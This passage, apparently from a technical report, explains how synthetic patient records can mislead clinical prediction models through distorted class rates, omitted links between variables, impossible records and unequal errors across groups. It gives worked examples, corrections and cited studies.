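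odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio measures how much more common the case's findings are with the outcome than without it. If the developer changes only the sizes of the classes, the likelihood ratio stays the same and the odds change in proportion to the base-rate odds. Here these rise from 275/2,800 to 1, which multiplies the odds of low priority by 10.2 for every case.

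A case with a true 20% chance of being low priority has odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Balancing multiplies those odds by 10.2 to give 2.55, or a probability of 72%.

| True chance of low priority | Score from a model trained on equal classes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 17% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 50% | 91% |

This effect doesn't occur in a model with all 20 answers, because the answers determine the label and the true chance is always 0% or 100%. The final version of OPTIMA uses only nine of the answers. The other eleven can move a respondent's average across the cut-off, so the label is uncertain and the effect returns. In ordinary medical prediction, the outcome is nearly always uncertain too.

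Balancing also changes what a 50% cut-off means, because a score of 50% now corresponds to a true chance of 8.9% that the case is low priority. Marking a case as low priority at that score makes sense only if leaving a low-priority patient too high in the queue is about ten times as harmful as moving a high-priority patient down, but in triage, delaying an urgent patient is usually the worse mistake.

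The effect is larger with four classes. The smallest class, "not a priority", had 36 cases and the largest, "priority", had 1,929. Balancing raised both to 25,000, which multiplies the odds of "not a priority" against "priority" by about 54. If a case has a 2% chance of being in the smallest class and a 98% chance of being in the largest, the balanced model will give the smallest class a probability of 52%.

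DDXPlus sets a minimum disease rate of 10%, which causes a similar distortion. A disease with a real rate of 1% is raised to 10%, so it becomes ten times as common relative to a disease with a rate of 50%. A model trained on the records will overestimate its relative probability by the same factor.

### Test scores on equal classes

Equal class sizes in the test set make a model's positive results look more reliable than they are. The table uses the dissertation's two-class results. The last column applies the same error rates to the original 275 low-priority and 2,800 high-priority cases.

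| Model | Low-priority cases it got right | High-priority cases it got right | "Low priority" results that are correct, equal classes | The same, original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 100% | 98% | 98% | 83% |
| Random forest | 99% | 93% | 93% | 58% |
| Neural network | 92% | 88% | 89% | 43% |

About four in ten of the people the random forest marks as low priority would actually be high priority, compared with fewer than one in ten on the balanced test set.

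Guerreiro concludes that balancing greatly improved the models, because the share of low-priority cases that XGBoost recognised rose from 62% without balancing to 100% with it. But each model's test set had the same mix as its training set, so the models were tested on different mixes. A fair comparison would test all of them on the same set of real records.

The dissertation says that the 100,000 synthetic records in the unbalanced version kept the original class proportions, but the published totals imply that only 1,799 of them, or 1.8%, were low priority, against 8.9% of the respondents. If the classes were otherwise unchanged, a model trained on these records would give a true 20% chance of being low priority a score of about 4%. Guerreiro then balanced the real data before fitting the copula, but only 18% of the new records were low priority, instead of half. Developers therefore need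 to count the classes in a generator's output, because the proportions may differ from those in the source data.

### Correcting the probabilities

If the developer knows both base rates, the distortion is easy to reverse. Let *q* be the model's score, *τ* the base rate in the training data and *π* the real one. The corrected probability *p* is

p = q(π/τ) / [q(π/τ) + (1 − q)(1 − π)/(1 − τ)]

With *q* = 0.72, *τ* = 0.5 and *π* = 0.089, *p* is 0.20, the true chance in the example. With more than two classes, the developer multiplies each class's score by its real rate divided by its training rate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

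The formula assumes that the records within each class are right and only the class sizes are wrong. Generated records may not meet this condition. Two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4, but in the Portuguese synthetic data the highest and lowest answers differ by 5 for all five questions that the team compared. At least one record per question therefore has an answer outside the scale.

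Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the correction on five public datasets with two kinds of tree-based model. It worked after undersampling, which randomly discards cases from the larger class, but failed after SMOTE, which creates new cases that change the distribution within the class they are added to. A copula also creates new cases, so the correction may also fail on records sampled from one.

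The alternative is to recalibrate the model's scores on a separate set of real records. In Liu's tests, one round of recalibration cut the calibration error by up to 66% with almost no loss in ranking accuracy. However, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, cites simulations from 2025 in which recalibration could not always repair the damage, so a developer should check the recalibrated scores on further real records.

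### When balancing is still reasonable

Balancing does little harm when the user needs only a ranking, because with two classes it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

Training on equal classes can also be right when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose one patient in 100 has a stroke and a missed stroke is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. The correct threshold is then a 1% risk. A model trained on equal classes gives a patient with that risk a score of 50%, so the usual 50% threshold produces the right decisions, although the model's scores overstate the risk. A developer could get the same decisions by keeping the original class proportions and lowering the threshold to 1%.

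Studies of real and simulated patients suggest that simply moving the threshold usually works as well as resampling. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a 2022 study of logistic regression found that undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all led to strongly overestimated risks without improving the AUC. These methods improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms only as much as moving the threshold did. A 2024 study of 1,566 prediction models built from four health databases found that random over- and undersampling generally did not raise the AUC and made the predicted risks too high.

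Liu's results are more favourable to SMOTE. SMOTE raised the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies by only about 0.9 percentage points, and its gains in ranking usually outweighed this increase. Random undersampling was far worse, raising the gap from 0.8 to 39.5 points in a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one.

The purpose of the model matters more than the choice between these methods. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which repeated a range of published clinical prediction tasks, advises against routine balancing when doctors need accurate probabilities, because it often makes calibration worse. The studies in this group tested resampling and SMOTE, not copulas. The change in the base rate is the same whichever method enlarges the smaller class, but a generator with information from outside the dataset might improve the ranking more than resampling and SMOTE did.

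### Rates that come with the software

Developers can also introduce wrong rates unintentionally. In *Automatic Extraction of Rules for Generating Synthetic Patient Data*, for example, the team calculated rates from the records of 1,441 people with glioblastoma, turned them into a Synthea module and generated about 100,000 synthetic patients.

The team ran Synthea with its default population, that of Massachusetts, so 52% of the synthetic patients were men, compared with about 60% of the real ones. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, the real figures would mean the disease is 1.5 times as common in men, but a model trained on the synthetic patients would learn a ratio of about 1.1.

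Age at diagnosis was wrong too. The team described it with a bell curve, one of the distributions Synthea offers. Real ages are lopsided, with most patients in a fairly narrow range and a few who are much younger, which a symmetrical curve cannot reproduce. Depending on the tumour's location, the average age came out 2.5% to 12.5% too low. If the real average were 64, a 12.5% error would be eight years. A model that used age to help decide who needs a brain scan would then overestimate the risk for younger patients and underestimate it for older ones.

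The shape of the curve may be only part of the explanation. A bell curve fitted to the real mean keeps that mean even when the data are lopsided, although it can shift the median. If the mean also fell, one possible cause is that some simulated people die or reach the present day before the age at which the program would have diagnosed them.

Other differences came from the team's own decisions. They removed the rarest tumour locations to protect privacy, so a model trained on the output would have no examples of those cases. They also kept patients whose later treatment or death was missing from the registry, and the generator produces incomplete histories at a similar rate. A model could wrongly classify patients with missing treatment records as untreated. The team did not train a decision-support model, so nobody has measured how much these errors would affect its decisions.

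A developer who generates records with a general-purpose language model may not set any rates. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2025) asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and a small version of GPT-4, to generate 250 British patients each, without specifying age, sex or ethnicity. They then compared the results with the 2021 census of England and Wales.

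| | Census | GPT-3.5 | Small GPT-4 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 49% | 64.7% | 92.8% |
| Under 25 | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Aged 45 to 49 | 6.4% | 22.4% | 70.8% |
| Aged 60 or over | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The small GPT-4 model used only nine different full names for its 250 patients, and 186 of the patients were called John. The researchers could estimate ethnicity from names only for the GPT-3.5 patients. An estimated 74.4% of those patients were White British, exactly the census figure, but none were in any of the Asian or Black categories. A developer who checked only the largest group would not have noticed that these groups were missing.

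Veenhuizen and O'Malley studied generated patients for teaching medical students and did not train a model on them. Newer language models, or prompts that specify the mix of patients, might give different results. Comparison with the census also understates the mismatch for a decision-support model, because hospital patients tend to be older than the general population and these two models produced nobody over 56.

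## How unrealistic links between variables change decisions

A generator can give every disease and finding its correct rate and still combine them wrongly. Parker and Miller (1989), in *Creation of Realistic Appearing Simulated Patient Cases*, met this problem when they generated practice patients for students from the knowledge base of QMR, the successor to Internist-1. The knowledge base lists the findings for about 600 diseases, with a score for how often each finding occurs in each disease. These lists alone were inadequate for simulating patients because the findings depend on one another.

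A generator that draws findings independently can produce impossible patients. In the list of findings for alcoholic hepatitis reprinted in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010), "male" and "female" are separate entries, with frequency scores of 4 and 2. *Case-based tutoring from a medical knowledge base* (Chin and Cooper, 1989) converted such scores to 80% and 20% for a similar teaching program. If a generator draws the two entries independently with these probabilities, 16% of its patients are both male and female (0.80 × 0.20), and another 16% are neither. The list also has separate entries for a slightly, moderately and massively enlarged liver. With the same conversion and independent draws, one patient in five would have at least two of these at once.

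To solve this, Parker and Miller used relations already stored in the knowledge base, called properties. Masarie, Miller and Myers (1985) write in *INTERNIST-I properties* that these relations give the diagnostic program a measure of common sense. *Learning from the experts*, whose simulator follows the same method, describes the steps. Each time the simulator gives a patient a finding, it removes any findings that have become impossible, so a pregnant patient cannot also be "not pregnant". It then moves up the findings that tend to accompany the new one, so after fever it considers chills early.

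A full causal model of every disease would have been better but was impractical. Chin and Cooper cite an estimate that building it would take about ten times the 25 person-years already spent on the knowledge base. Miller gives an average of 85 findings per disease, which makes 3,570 pairs of findings to consider for each disease.

Without such knowledge, a generator can leave out a real dependency, add a false one, or produce a combination of values that no patient can have. Impossible combinations are the easiest to notice, but an omitted dependency can harm decisions more.

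### Counting the same evidence twice

*ILIAD as a Patient Case Simulator To Teach Medical Problem Solving* (Cundick, Turner and colleagues, 1989) gives a medical example. Crackling sounds in one part of the chest suggest that the lung tissue there has become solid, as happens in pneumonia. A chest X-ray shows the solid tissue directly. Once a doctor has seen the X-ray, the crackles add no information, so counting both counts the same evidence twice.

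An invented example shows the effect on a trained model. A disease affects 10% of patients. Two findings each occur in 80% of the sick and 20% of the well, and in reality they always appear together. The generator uses the correct rates but draws the findings independently.

| Findings present | Real patients per 1,000 | Share who are sick | Generated patients per 1,000 | Share who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
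| Both | 260 | 31% | 100 | 64% |
| Only one | 0 | – | 320 | 10% |
| Neither | 740 | 2.7% | 580 | 0.7% |

Before any findings, the odds of disease are 1 to 9. Each finding is four times as common in the sick as in the well, but the two together carry only as much information as one. The pair should therefore raise the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The generator multiplies the odds by four twice, which gives 16 to 9, or 64%. A flexible model trained on unlimited records learns the 64%, as expected from the general argument about log loss.

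With a decision threshold of 50%, the model recommends treating all 260 real patients who have both findings, although 180 of them are well. Waiting would have left the 80 ill patients untreated. An unnecessary treatment and a missed illness count equally at this threshold, so treating all 260 is worse than waiting by the equivalent of 100 unnecessary treatments per 1,000 patients.

The model still looks calibrated on the generator's own records, because 64 of every 100 generated patients with both findings are sick. Among the 260 real patients with both findings, it predicts about 166 cases, but 80 occur.

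Double counting also makes the model underestimate the risk for patients without the findings. If a hospital investigates anyone with a risk above 2%, it should investigate the 740 patients with neither finding, whose real risk is 2.7%. The model estimates their risk at 0.7%, so it recommends sending them home.

The error grows with the number of redundant findings. When three findings that always appear together are present, the model gives a probability of 88%, and with five it gives 99%. The correct probability is 31% in both cases. Findings that match only some of the time can also cause an error. If the second finding copies the first in some patients and varies independently in the rest, the correct probability for a patient with both drops below 50% once copying affects about 22% of patients.

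An omitted dependency can also make the model too cautious. Suppose the findings are independent among the sick, but in well people they have separate harmless causes that seldom coincide, so only 1% of the well have both. Then 64 sick and 9 well patients per 1,000 have both findings, and a patient with both has an 88% probability of being sick. A model trained on records from a generator that ignores the dependency still learns 64%.

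A developer with real records can detect this fault by checking whether pairs of variables are correlated to the same degree in the real and generated records. In the main example, the correlation between the two findings is 1 among real patients and 0.17 among generated ones. But developers often build generators by hand because they lack real records, and published figures usually give the frequency of each symptom separately.

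Some developers therefore still draw symptoms separately. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Disease Diagnosis* (2020) describes 30,000 artificial patients across 90 diseases, based on SymCat, the symptom database that Al-Ars and colleagues also used. The generator draws each symptom of the chosen disease independently of the others. The team trained its diagnosis model on 80% of these records and tested it on the remaining 20%, so double counting would not lower the test score.

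In *Learning from the experts*, the neural network scored ten percentage points higher than the calculation that treats findings as independent on simulated cases without laboratory results. Links between findings may explain part of this gap, but so could the calculation's probabilities, which the team took from rescaled expert-system points and which may not match how often the findings occurred. A logistic regression trained on the same cases reached 73%, so training on linked findings did not guarantee a better result.

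### Blood counts drawn one measurement at a time

In *Machine learning-based models for screening of anemia and leukemia*, Amjad, Hussain and colleagues (2025) trained a model on synthetic blood counts and tested it on real ones. The model sorted routine counts into four classes: normal, anaemia, leukaemia, and both diseases together. The researchers had 287 usable reports from laboratories in two Pakistani cities, including only 17 with anaemia alone and 28 with leukaemia alone. Within each class, they fitted a separate distribution to each of 14 measurements, then drew 500 synthetic reports. They acknowledge that they modelled each measurement independently.

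Some of these measurements can be calculated from others. The average volume of a red blood cell equals the share of the blood that red cells occupy, divided by the number of red cells per unit volume of blood. If red cells make up 40% of the blood and there are 5 million per microlitre, the average volume has to be 80 femtolitres. Drawing each value independently could put 95 femtolitres in the same report.

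Sampling the variables independently within each class can also lead a model to count the same evidence more than once. Haemoglobin, the red cell count and the share of the blood that red cells occupy usually fall together in anaemia, so three low values are little more informative than one. A model trained on the synthetic reports can learn to treat them as three separate pieces of evidence.

The best model, a random forest, reached 98% accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest. But 2,000 of the 2,287 reports in the dataset were synthetic, so the figure mostly measures how well the model recognises the generator's classes. When Amjad and colleagues tested the model on 270 real reports from Iraq, which specialists had labelled, accuracy fell to 75%.

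Most of the errors were false alarms. The model flagged leukaemia, alone or with anaemia, in 78 of the 80 patients the specialists considered leukaemic, but also in 62 of the 190 others. The team envisages sending the clinician an urgent alert when the model suspects leukaemia, so about a third of patients without the disease would trigger one.

Double counting could produce errors like these, because mildly abnormal values would add up to strong evidence of disease. The study cannot show that double counting caused them, because the Iraqi reports differed from the training data in other ways. Leukaemia, alone or with anaemia, made up 53% of the training records but 30% of the Iraqi ones, and a base rate that is too high would cause false alarms by itself. The specialists also assigned the Iraqi labels from ranges of the blood values, so some labels may be wrong. The 500 synthetic anaemia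 reports were based on 17 patients, so they would be unreliable even if they preserved every link between variables.

Amjad and colleagues suggest that strong correlations in the training data for the two leukaemia classes misled the model. Those correlations could only have come from the 287 real reports, since the synthetic reports had none within a class. Amjad and colleagues don't report how a model trained only on the real reports performed on the same Iraqi patients, which would have shown whether the synthetic data helped or harmed.

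### What a Gaussian copula cannot represent

Amjad and colleagues recommend trying copulas, which preserve links between variables. A Gaussian copula would largely solve the double counting, because it stores a correlation for every pair of variables and can make two findings appear together. But it stores nothing about three variables at once, so each variable's distribution and the pairwise correlations determine how often every larger combination occurs.

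This matters when an effect occurs only when two other conditions both hold. In an invented example, 10% of patients take drug A and 10% take drug B, independently. The risk of serious bleeding is 50% for patients who take both drugs and 2% for all other patients. Suppose a Gaussian copula reproduces every rate and every pairwise link exactly.

| Drugs taken | Patients per 1,000 | Real risk of bleeding | Risk in the copula's records |
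|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 50% | about 16% |
| Only one | 180 | 2% | about 6% |
| Neither | 810 | 2% | about 1.6% |

The copula misrepresents the effect of taking both drugs because it fits each drug's link to bleeding separately. One in ten users of drug A also takes drug B, so the average bleeding risk among users of A is 6.8%. The copula treats this as a mild link between A and bleeding, does the same for B, and combines the two links for patients who take both.

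A model trained on these records would give the wrong advice at many thresholds. If doctors stop one of the drugs when the predicted risk is above 20%, all ten patients with the dangerous combination stay on both drugs. If the threshold is 5%, doctors stop one of the drugs for those ten, but they also take 180 patients off a drug that is safe for them.

How much of an effect the copula preserves depends on the strength of the pairwise links. If half the patients took each drug and the bleeding risk with both was 30%, the copula would give a risk of about 28% for patients on both, because each drug's average link with bleeding would be strong. In the earlier example of the two blood thinners, where patients need exactly one of the drugs, the pairwise links are zero and the copula would preserve none of the effect.

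A Gaussian copula assumes that one variable steadily rises or falls with another. But very low and very high potassium levels can both disturb the heartbeat. If these two effects cancel out, the correlation between potassium and heartbeat problems is close to zero, and the generated records show almost no link between them.

A Bayesian network can represent the drug interaction if it has a full table with a separate bleeding risk for each combination of drugs. When a variable has too many causes for a full table, developers may use the noisy-OR shortcut, as Rabaey, Arno and colleagues (2024) do in *SynSUM*. Noisy-OR treats each cause separately, so if neither drug alone raises the risk, it gives patients who take both drugs a risk of 2%.

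Estimating a full table from data is also difficult. Among 1,000 real patients, only about ten take both drugs, so the standard error of their estimated risk would be 16 percentage points. A developer may reasonably prefer a copula's blurred estimate for most combinations and ask an expert about the few interactions known to be dangerous.

In Shrivastava's census test, performance fell when the generator drew every column independently, and adding pairwise correlations recovered much of the loss, which fits this account. But drawing the columns independently removed every link at once, including those with the outcome, so the test does not measure how much performance falls when a generator omits a single dependency between two inputs.

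### Links that do not exist

A developer who tries to correct one link between variables can create a false one. Chin and Cooper did not want to tell students the same thing twice, so their program grouped strongly dependent findings, such as two measures of low red blood cells, and allowed each patient at most one finding from each group. It gave each group the probability of its most common finding. This suits students, who learn nothing from the second measure, but the cases list only the findings that are present. A developer who treats every unlisted finding as absent would train a model on patients who never have both findings.

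In the double-counting example, this method gives exactly one of the two findings to 80% of the sick and 20% of the well. The probability of disease is 2.7% with neither finding and 31% with one, both correct for what the findings mean. But real patients have both findings, and the training records contain no such case. In the records, having one finding rather than neither multiplies the odds of disease by 16. A logistic regression would multiply them by 16 again for the second finding and predict 88%, which is even further from the correct 31% than the 64% from independent draws.

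False links can also come from the source of the numbers. Fansi Tchango and colleagues generated patients with one disease each, and *CLIMB* combined them into patients with several. It used a language model to estimate how much more or less often each pair of diseases occurs together than chance would predict. In a second check, a language model proposed pairs that cannot occur together, and clinicians verified these.

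Suppose the language model's estimates make two unrelated diseases occur together three times as often as they would by chance. If the second disease affects 5% of patients, a model trained on the combined records will estimate a 15% risk of it for patients with the first. A hospital that tests for the second disease when the estimated risk exceeds 10% would then test all of these patients unnecessarily.

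*CLIMB* merges two records by giving the combined patient every yes-or-no finding present in either record and the higher value of any graded finding, such as pain. This assumes that one disease never hides a symptom of the other, and that two diseases that each cause moderate pain never cause severe pain together.

### Patients who could not exist

Impossible combinations attracted attention early because they are obviously wrong. Chin and Cooper warned that a 1970s-style generator for abdominal pain, which drew 35 findings from a table of their frequencies in six diseases, could produce a pregnant man. In their own field, heart disease, independent draws could give a patient both atrial fibrillation and a notched P wave on the heart tracing, even though atrial fibrillation eliminates the P wave.

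An impossible record, such as a pregnant man, often does little harm because no real patient will match it, but it can be a sign that the generator also misrepresents possible patients. Suppose half of a department's patients are women, 10% of the women are pregnant, and a generator assigns pregnancy to 5% of all patients regardless of sex. Among 1,000 generated patients, 25 are pregnant men and only 25 are pregnant women, instead of 50. A model given a patient's sex but not her pregnancy status learns that women have a 5% probability of being pregnant. If the department offers a pregnancy test when that probability is above 8%, the model recommends the test to none of the women, although 10% of them are pregnant.

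Deleting the pregnant men does not correct this, because 25 of the 500 women, or 5%, are still pregnant. Cundick and colleagues planned a separate check for each problem. An expert would first read individual cases for absurdities, such as a 68-year-old man with a complicated pregnancy. The team would then check whether the simulator produced the combinations of findings that commonly occur together in real patients.

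The largest study of such records, *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025), used a much broader definition. It counted a synthetic record as a hallucination if nobody in the population had exactly the same values, after grouping numbers into ranges. The study treated each of 12 health datasets, which covered about 30,000 to 4 million people, as a complete population. The researchers made 6,354 versions of these datasets by choosing different sets of variables. They then trained seven generators, including a Bayesian network, decision trees and several neural networks, on 10,000 records from each version.

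By this definition, 99.1% of the records in the median dataset were hallucinations, and the rate ranged from 0.3% to 100% across datasets. The rate rose with the number of variables and the number of possible values. The definition covers a woman with prostate cancer, but also an ordinary patient whose record has no exact match. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations, so many real patients from the following year would also count as hallucinations.

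Pilgram and colleagues then trained prediction models on the synthetic records and tested them on 10,000 real ones. For most generators, the hallucination rate had no detectable effect on the AUC. The largest significant loss was 0.0002 per percentage point, or 0.02 if the rate rose from zero to 100%. However, only 8,766 of the 44,478 trained generators came from populations in which the rate varied enough to test for an effect.

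A plausible reason for the small effect is that many of the mismatches involve variables unrelated to the outcome. If a generator pairs patients with the wrong home district, every record could be a hallucination, but a model that predicts death from age and blood pressure would be unaffected. Other mismatches involve very rare values, such as an unusual diagnosis code, that will seldom appear in the records the model is later used on.

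Training on synthetic records reduced accuracy in this study, sometimes by a lot. For hospital discharges in California, tree-based models had a median AUC of 0.67 when trained on synthetic records, compared with 0.81 when trained on real ones. The drop for neural networks was much smaller, from 0.85 to 0.82. The hallucination rate does not explain these losses. Wrong links between the inputs and the outcome might explain them, but the study did not measure those links.

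Double counting in its simplest form would also leave the AUC unchanged. A model that gives patients with both findings a 64% risk instead of 31%, and patients with neither 0.7% instead of 2.7%, still ranks them in the right order, so it has the same AUC as a correct model. The study therefore provides little evidence about decisions that depend on a threshold.

A generator's hallucination rate can reveal little about the advice a model trained on its records will give. Each record from the fever generator in the earlier sections contains two findings and a label, so only eight different records are possible. All eight occur among real patients, so the hallucination rate is zero, but the trained model gives the wrong advice for every patient with only a fever.

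## What happens to groups whose differences the generator leaves out

The fever generator misled the model about every patient with only a fever. A generator can also be accurate for most patients with a finding but wrong for a minority in whom the finding means something else. The network in *SimSUM*, for example, has no variable for age or sex, so it cannot represent that older people with pneumonia often have no fever.

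A generator can misrepresent a minority group in two ways. It may produce too few records of the group, or it may produce the right number but give them the majority's relationship between findings and outcome. Developers can correct a shortage by adding records of the group, but adding records with the wrong relationship only repeats the error.

### A marker that means the opposite in a minority

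Suppose, using invented numbers, that a blood test looks for a marker that half of all patients have. Group A makes up 90% and group B 10% of both the patients with the marker and those without it. Having the marker means a higher chance of disease in group A but a lower chance in group B.

| | Real risk in group A | Real risk in group B | Risk in the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 40% | 10% | 37% |
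| Without the marker | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |

The generator leaves out group, so its risks are averages over all patients: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37% with the marker, and 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5% without it. A flexible model trained on the generator's records learns these two averages.

With a decision threshold of 20%, the model recommends treating everyone who has the marker and nobody else. This is right for all of group A, but in group B it gives patients with a 10% risk treatment they do not need and leaves those with a 30% risk untreated.

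The model looks perfectly calibrated on the generator's records. It also looks that way on real patients if the hospital checks them all together, because 185 of every 500 patients with the marker are ill, which is 37%. The error appears only when the hospital checks each group separately.

| Result among real patients | Everyone | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the model would treat | 50% | 50% | 50% |
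| Ill patients it would treat | 83% | 89% | 25% |
| Well patients it would treat | 41% | 39% | 56% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.34 |

In group B, the model ranks patients less accurately than random guessing would. At this threshold, one missed illness counts as four unnecessary treatments. By that measure, the wrong advice adds the equivalent of 50 unnecessary treatments per 1,000 patients, and all of this harm falls on the 100 patients in group B.

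Some measures of fairness would not detect the problem either. Demographic parity, for instance, requires a model to give a positive prediction to the same share of each group. *FairTabGen* (2025), which presents a generator of synthetic health data, tests classifiers on real records and reports better demographic parity than existing generators achieve. The marker model would score perfectly on that measure while missing three-quarters of the ill patients in group B.

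### What changing the head counts does

Suppose the developer adds a column for group and correctly assigns 10% of the records to group B, but still draws the illness from the marker alone. A model that uses the new column still learns risks of 37% and 7.5% for both groups, and would learn the same risks if group B made up half the records.

Having too few records from a group is a different problem from leaving out its differences, because generating more records can help. Suppose the generator has the correct risks for both groups but assigns only 1% of the records to group B. A sample of 1,000 records would include only about ten group B patients, but with enough records, a model that is given each patient's group can learn all four risks.

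But the model needs group membership as an input. Without it, the model can learn only one risk for each marker value, even from a perfect generator, and changing each group's share of the records can move the errors from one group to the other. If group B makes up half the records, the model learns a risk of 25% with the marker and 17.5% without, and its advice stays the same. If group B makes up more than two-thirds, the advice reverses and becomes right for group B but wrong for group A.

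### Head counts in synthetic intensive-care records

Early work on the problem concentrated on head counts. Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, adapted a measure from clinical trials called log disparity:

log disparity = log(odds of belonging to the group in the synthetic data / odds in the real data)

The result is zero if the group has the same share in both datasets and negative if it is rarer in the synthetic one. Bhanot and colleagues called a group under-represented if the ratio of the odds was below 0.9, and highly under-represented if it was below 0.8. For a group that makes up 10% of real patients, these limits correspond to synthetic shares of about 9.1% and 8.2%.

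They applied the measure to a published synthetic version of records from MIMIC-III, the intensive-care collection. These records had been generated with a generative adversarial network to reproduce a study of race and death within 30 days. White and Asian patients were highly over-represented, while Black patients and patients who died were highly under-represented. Black patients were under-represented in every age group up to 80.

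Because the synthetic records include too few deaths, a model trained on them would underestimate the risk of dying. The effect of having too few Black patients is less certain. If their records had the right relationships between variables and the model used race as an input, its predictions for them would be less precise but not consistently too high or too low. Bhanot and colleagues compared datasets and did not measure the errors of a trained model, so their counts cannot show how much harm the shortage of Black patients would do.

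Another of their cases shows that synthetic data can contain the right share of each group and still misrepresent how some groups behave. In a synthetic version of a US survey of how people spend their time, almost every combination of age and sex had about the right share. But the synthetic data reproduced the day-to-day pattern of sleep much better for people aged 15 to 24 than for people aged 75 or over. In the real survey, the younger people slept longer at weekends, while the older people slept about the same every day.

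### Generators that are too simple for one group

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, propose to compare what each group loses when synthetic data replace real data:

loss for a group = performance after training on real data − performance after training on synthetic data

Both figures come from tests on real members of the group. The generator has a disparate impact if the losses differ between groups by more than a chosen tolerance. In the marker example, a model trained on real records that include the group would have an AUC of 0.75 in group A and 0.66 in group B. Training on the generator's records instead lowers the AUC by about 0.3 in group B and leaves it unchanged in group A.

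This definition treats the real data as sound. Most earlier work on fair generators assumed that the real data were biased and tried to produce records from a fairer distribution. The two aims conflict when groups really differ, because a generator that removes the link between group and illness also removes information that doctors need.

Andrey and colleagues separate two causes of unequal losses between groups. A group may have too few patients, or patients who vary too much, for reliable estimates. Or the generator may be too simple to represent the links between variables in that group, however many patients it learns from. The second problem can affect even a group that makes up half the population, if its links are more complicated than the other group's.

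MST, one of the generators they study, connects the variables in a tree, which allows only one path between any two variables. In the marker example, a tree can link the marker to illness and the group to illness, but it cannot make the marker's effect depend on the group. With unlimited real records, the fitted tree would reproduce both links exactly but still give group B patients a risk of about 34% with the marker and 7% without it. The real figures are 10% and 30%.

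That generator includes a column for group and produces the right number of patients and the right overall rate of illness in each group (22.5% in A and 20% in B). A developer who checked all three would find nothing wrong. A Gaussian copula has a similar weakness because it also stores only pairwise links.

### Errors by group in trained models

Few studies have measured how a trained model's errors differ between groups. *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models* (Alattal, Draghi and colleagues, 2026) did so for five generators. One was BayesBoost, which fits a Bayesian network and generates extra records of under-represented patients. The other four were neural networks: CTGAN, CopulaGAN, DECAF and a variational autoencoder called TVAE.

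The team used 10,000 people's records to predict heart attacks and 1,879 people's records to predict diabetes, and set aside 20% of each dataset for testing. It ran each generator 150 times and trained three kinds of model on the output. The heart records came from a synthetic version of British family doctors' records, so the test patients treated as real in that experiment were also artificial.

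Alattal and colleagues kept the links between ethnicity and illness because ethnicity can matter in diagnosis. They compared every other ethnic group with Asian patients. One of their measures, equalised odds, compares the groups' chances of a positive prediction separately for ill patients and for well patients. A ratio of 1 means the groups are equal.

For heart attacks, BayesBoost's records produced slightly better overall results than the original records. Random forests trained on them had an accuracy of 0.919, against 0.914 for those trained on the original records, and an AUC of 0.896 against 0.884. But the differences between groups grew. With the original records, the largest equalised-odds ratio that the paper mentions is 1.23, for White patients. With BayesBoost's records, the ratios were between 1.50 and 1.71 for Black patients, depending on the kind of model, and between 0.46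 and 0.60 for the small group labelled "other".

BayesBoost had nearly doubled the number of records from some minorities, but this did not make the errors equal across groups. The exact ratios should be treated with some caution because the heart test set held 2,000 people in six ethnic groups, and the smaller groups may have included few heart attacks. Repeating the generation 150 times averages out random variation in the synthetic records but does not add test patients.

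The choice of measure also matters. When Alattal and colleagues compared the share of positive predictions that were correct between groups, BayesBoost came closest to equality of all the generators. With a random forest, the ratio for Black patients was 1.00. If disease rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both this share and the equalised-odds rates, so a developer has to decide which errors matter more.

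In one example from the diabetes data, however, TVAE generated no Asian patients, but the models trained on its records still had equalised-odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.14, fairly close to equality. One possible explanation is that the findings meant much the same for Asian patients as for everyone else in these data, in which case leaving the group out would do little harm.

We can learn little about the groups from some of the most extreme ratios, because a model that is almost guessing can produce nearly any ratio. The model trained on CopulaGAN's diabetes records had a ratio of 2.17 for White patients, but its AUC was only 0.505.

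A model that guesses can also look fair, since it may make the same errors in every group. This makes it harder to interpret the trade-offs between fairness and usefulness that some comparisons report. Warnecke, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, found such trade-offs when they compared TabFairGAN, DECAF, TVAE and CTGAN on a public medical dataset. In education data, Joksimovic and Siemens (2025) found that DECAF gave the best balance between privacy and fairness, but that models trained on its records predicted less well. To know whether any patients had gained, a hospital would need each group's errors as well as a fairness score.

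Language models can pass on group differences that are false. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025), researchers put biased examples into the prompts of several older models and trained classifiers on the resulting tables. As the bias rate rose from 0 to 0.6, the gap between groups in the share of positive predictions grew from 5 to 35 percentage points with one model and from 34 to 57 with another. Ordinary performance measures hardly changed. The datasets covered income and reoffending as well as diabetes, so the effect is not confined to medicine.

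### Why privacy noise can affect small groups more

Some generators protect patients through *differential privacy*, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record has only a limited effect on the output. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outputs, the guarantee is

P(output from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, one patient's presence can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

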